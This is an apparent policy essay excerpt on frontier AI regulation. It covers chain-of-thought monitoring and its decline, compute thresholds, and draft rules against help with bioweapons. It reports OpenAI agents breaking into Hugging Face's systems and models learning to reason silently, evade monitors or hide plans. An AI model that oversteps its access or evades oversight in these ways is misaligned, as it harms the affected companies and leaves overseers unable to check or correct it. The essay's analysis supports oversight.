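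Replacing the test is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure. A developer's own staff usually know best how to get the best performance from their model, so an official test run by someone else may underestimate the model's abilities.

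### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many models write out their working in ordinary language, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can have another program read this text and stop the model if it seems to be planning something harmful.

There is a good argument for requiring AI developers to monitor their models' written reasoning, because a mandate prevents failures like the one at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the agents, but the system wasn't running at the time.

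Nobody designed chain of thought to make models monitorable, and this monitorability may not last. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a new and fragile opportunity. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes it to "good fortune rather than inevitability".

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning to work. The model must need to write out its reasoning to do complex work. People must be able to read what it writes. The text must match the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must detect harmful plans in the text. Reading the reasoning must also reveal something that watching the model's actions would not. A law that only required models to write out their reasoning would not guarantee any of these conditions, since a model could reach an answer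 internally and then write plausible reasons for it.

The UK AI Security Institute has been tracking whether these conditions still hold. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews and expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

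One of their measures is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. According to Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, earlier models could manage mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed problems that would take about 40. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that recent models had better control and were more successful at getting past monitors. A rule based on OpenAI's March finding would have been out of date within nine months. The Robens committee found that new regulations took far longer than that to become law.

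*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, helps to explain the decline. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower figure. The study found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, could do more reasoning without writing it down. Some design changes had the same effect. Later training could also give models more control over what they wrote.

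Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so a developer that builds a better model will tend to get one that depends less on its written reasoning, whether or not anyone wants that. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and wants every leading company to publish its own figures. Wang and colleagues rightly call their measures imperfect, because a model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently may still write out its working when it has the chance.

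A law could ban designs that let a model do more of its reasoning outside the text. Press reports said that GPT-6 Astra has such a design, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. But a ban would not address the effect of better pretraining. A law could instead forbid developers from penalising a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning, because this can teach it to hide a bad plan without giving it up. An inspector could check training records for such penalties. The rule is sensible, but it addresses only one cause, and the reasoning can also affect the grading by accident.

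Davies and Bearman propose a milder approach, in which developers would report one indicator for each of the five conditions and choose their own tests. This leaves room for better methods and makes gaming harder. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five indicators, but at least one of them has reported each indicator. The weakness is that a company can disclose bad news and carry on. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, attracted much criticism, and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational damage may not be enough.

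An outsider would also struggle to check the indicators. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed how much of the models' reasoning customers could see in May 2026. OpenAI gave them summaries, and Anthropic left the reasoning out by default for its most capable models. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold the full text, because competitors can train their own models on it. A regulator would therefore need access that ordinary customers don't have.

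The decline may not be permanent. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, and it improved monitorability in all three. If it also works on frontier models, a firm legal requirement might push companies to use it.

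*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI must not become harder for people to scrutinise as it becomes more capable. A law could put that into practice by requiring each developer to show that it can catch misbehaviour in a new model at least as reliably as in the last one, whether by keeping the model's reasoning readable or by some other means. That would be a better rule than a ban on particular designs, but because it sets a goal, somebody would have to judge whether the developer had met it.

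### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

A law on frontier AI also has to define which models it covers, and legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under the American one of 10²⁶.

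The great advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate whether a model will cross it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training. But Schuett and colleagues write that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. They saw the threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, which no model had reached at the time. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is first-hand information.

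Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, what once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵. A newer company could then build an equally capable model without crossing the law's computation threshold, and never be covered. Anthropic would still be covered as long as it had trained at least one model above the threshold, because most of the duties fall on the company. But duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report on release, would not apply to a model below the threshold.

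*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had warned of this almost two years earlier, observing that nearly every major AI law, in force or in draft, assumed companies would make models more capable mainly by scaling up pretraining. Kaplan now says that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, but still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

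Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders would have thought the law covered models that it didn't. Only someone with the company's records can apply the threshold properly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will let outside evaluators work inside it and monitor figures including how it divides its computing power, which would help.

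One possible replacement for the number is a limit based partly on pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits of this kind and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and thinks loss is an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that a limit on loss alone would miss whatever a model gained from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

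*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating companies rather than models, since "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news". This suits duties such as security and incident reporting, which concern the whole company. It would do less about a small firm that trained one dangerous model, so the regulator also needs the power to cover a particular model whatever its size, as the EU's AI Act allows. The threshold would then serve only the purpose that Schuett and colleagues gave it, and setting it wrongly would matter less.

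### One hazard, three draft rules

Suppose a legislature wants to stop frontier models from helping a novice to make a biological weapon. It could choose among these drafts:

- **Required filter.** The developer must run an approved filter on every request and answer, on every route into the model, and block any that concern making such a weapon.
- **Five-point limit.** The developer may not release the model if access to it raises novices' success rate in a harmless simulated task by more than five percentage points.
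- **Safety case.** The developer may not release the model until the regulator has accepted an argument, with evidence, that it gives novices no significant help.

| | Required filter | Five-point limit | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible if the model helps someone? | Largely the regulator, who approved the filter | The developer for meeting the limit, the legislature for choosing it | The developer, and the regulator who accepted the case |
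| Can an inspector check compliance? | Yes, by trying every route | Yes, with a statistician and the trial records | Only with specialist help |
| Does the rule survive new methods? | Only while such filters work and the developer runs the model itself | Mostly, if somebody keeps the task realistic | Yes |
| How easily can a developer comply on paper? | Easily, if the approved filter is weak | Fairly easily, with a trial that is unlikely to find much | Very easily, if nobody challenges the case |
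| What if evidence is missing? | The developer complies, and nobody knows whether the filter works | It depends on who has to prove what | The regulator should refuse, but may not |

The filter rule is easiest to enforce when a developer has left the filter switched off, because the breach is obvious and nobody has to show that harm followed. But a filter approved this year may be useless next year, and the rule doesn't require the developer to check whether it still works. The rule also does nothing about models that people can download and run without the filter.

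Testing against the five-point limit takes a lot of people, although the limit looks the most objective. It follows a kind of trial described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in which one group of novices attempts a simulation with a model, another attempts it without, and researchers compare their success rates. Suppose 5 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 100 succeed with it. The difference is three points, which is under the limit, but the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is nearly seven points either way, so the true difference could be almost ten. To narrow the margin to two points, the developer would need about 1,160 people in each group.

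The rule's wording therefore matters more than the five-point threshold. If the regulator can block a release only when a trial proves that the increase exceeds five points, the developer has an incentive to run the smallest trial it can, because a small trial rarely proves this. If the developer must prove that the increase is below five points, it has to pay for the large trial.

The choice of comparison group can also weaken the rule. Novices without the new model might still use last year's. If each new model adds four points to their success rate, every release passes, but after five releases novices succeed 20 points more often than at the start. The rule would have to compare against people with no AI help at all, who may soon be hard to find.

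Trials of that size are also slow, and Google released two Gemini models six days apart in November 2026. A developer would want to argue that a new model is close enough to one it has already tested. That may often be true, but the Ministry of Defence reasoned the same way when it compared the Chinook Mk 3's cockpit with the Dutch one. Somebody has to examine the differences between the models, and applying the numerical rule then requires a safety case.

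Only the safety case makes the developer ask questions such as whether a patient novice could combine help from several models. But it is also the only draft that a developer can satisfy with good writing. The Nimrod's project team called the fatal hazard tolerable, and a developer could do the same with an inconclusive trial.

Using all three would be reasonable for this hazard. The filter check needs little skill and could start now. The developer would have to run the trial, carry the burden of proof, and explain in the safety case why the filter and the trial are enough for the particular model. If a government has no one who can judge the safety case, it should still keep the other two.

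### Where the comparison with 1990s software breaks down

When the Ministry of Defence mandated proof in 1991, it was clear what a proof would establish. The wind alarm's proof covered every possible input, as long as the specification, compiler and computer were sound. The dispute was over whether suppliers could produce such proofs and whether they were worth the money.

With frontier AI the position is nearly the reverse. Developers can run filters, monitor reasoning and test for dangerous abilities, and the leading ones already do. But they can't say how much any of this establishes about a whole model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the "efficacy and limits" of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood".

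The missing specification is a large part of the reason. An engineer can write down when the wind alarm should sound, but nobody has defined, in terms that a proof could use, which answers about biology help a student and which help a poisoner. Even with such a definition, an engineer would have to prove something about billions of numbers that no person chose individually. Engineers can prove narrow properties of small neural networks, but not that a frontier model will never give dangerous help.

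The ministry was also the customer, so it could require a technique by contract, pay for it, and refuse equipment built without it. An AI regulator usually buys nothing from the developer, and the developer may be able to launch in another country first.

So the success of proof on SHOLIS is no reason to expect that mandating today's AI safety techniques would work as well. The failures of 00-55 don't fully apply to AI either, because suppliers complained that the standard demanded too much rigour, and no AI technique is yet rigorous enough to prompt that complaint.

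The old methods still apply to the ordinary software around a model. A program that decides whether a request must pass through a filter, or whether an agent may open an internet connection, can have a precise specification. An engineer could prove that every request goes through the filter before it reaches the model. The proof would not show how well the filter works, but it would rule out a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor chats.
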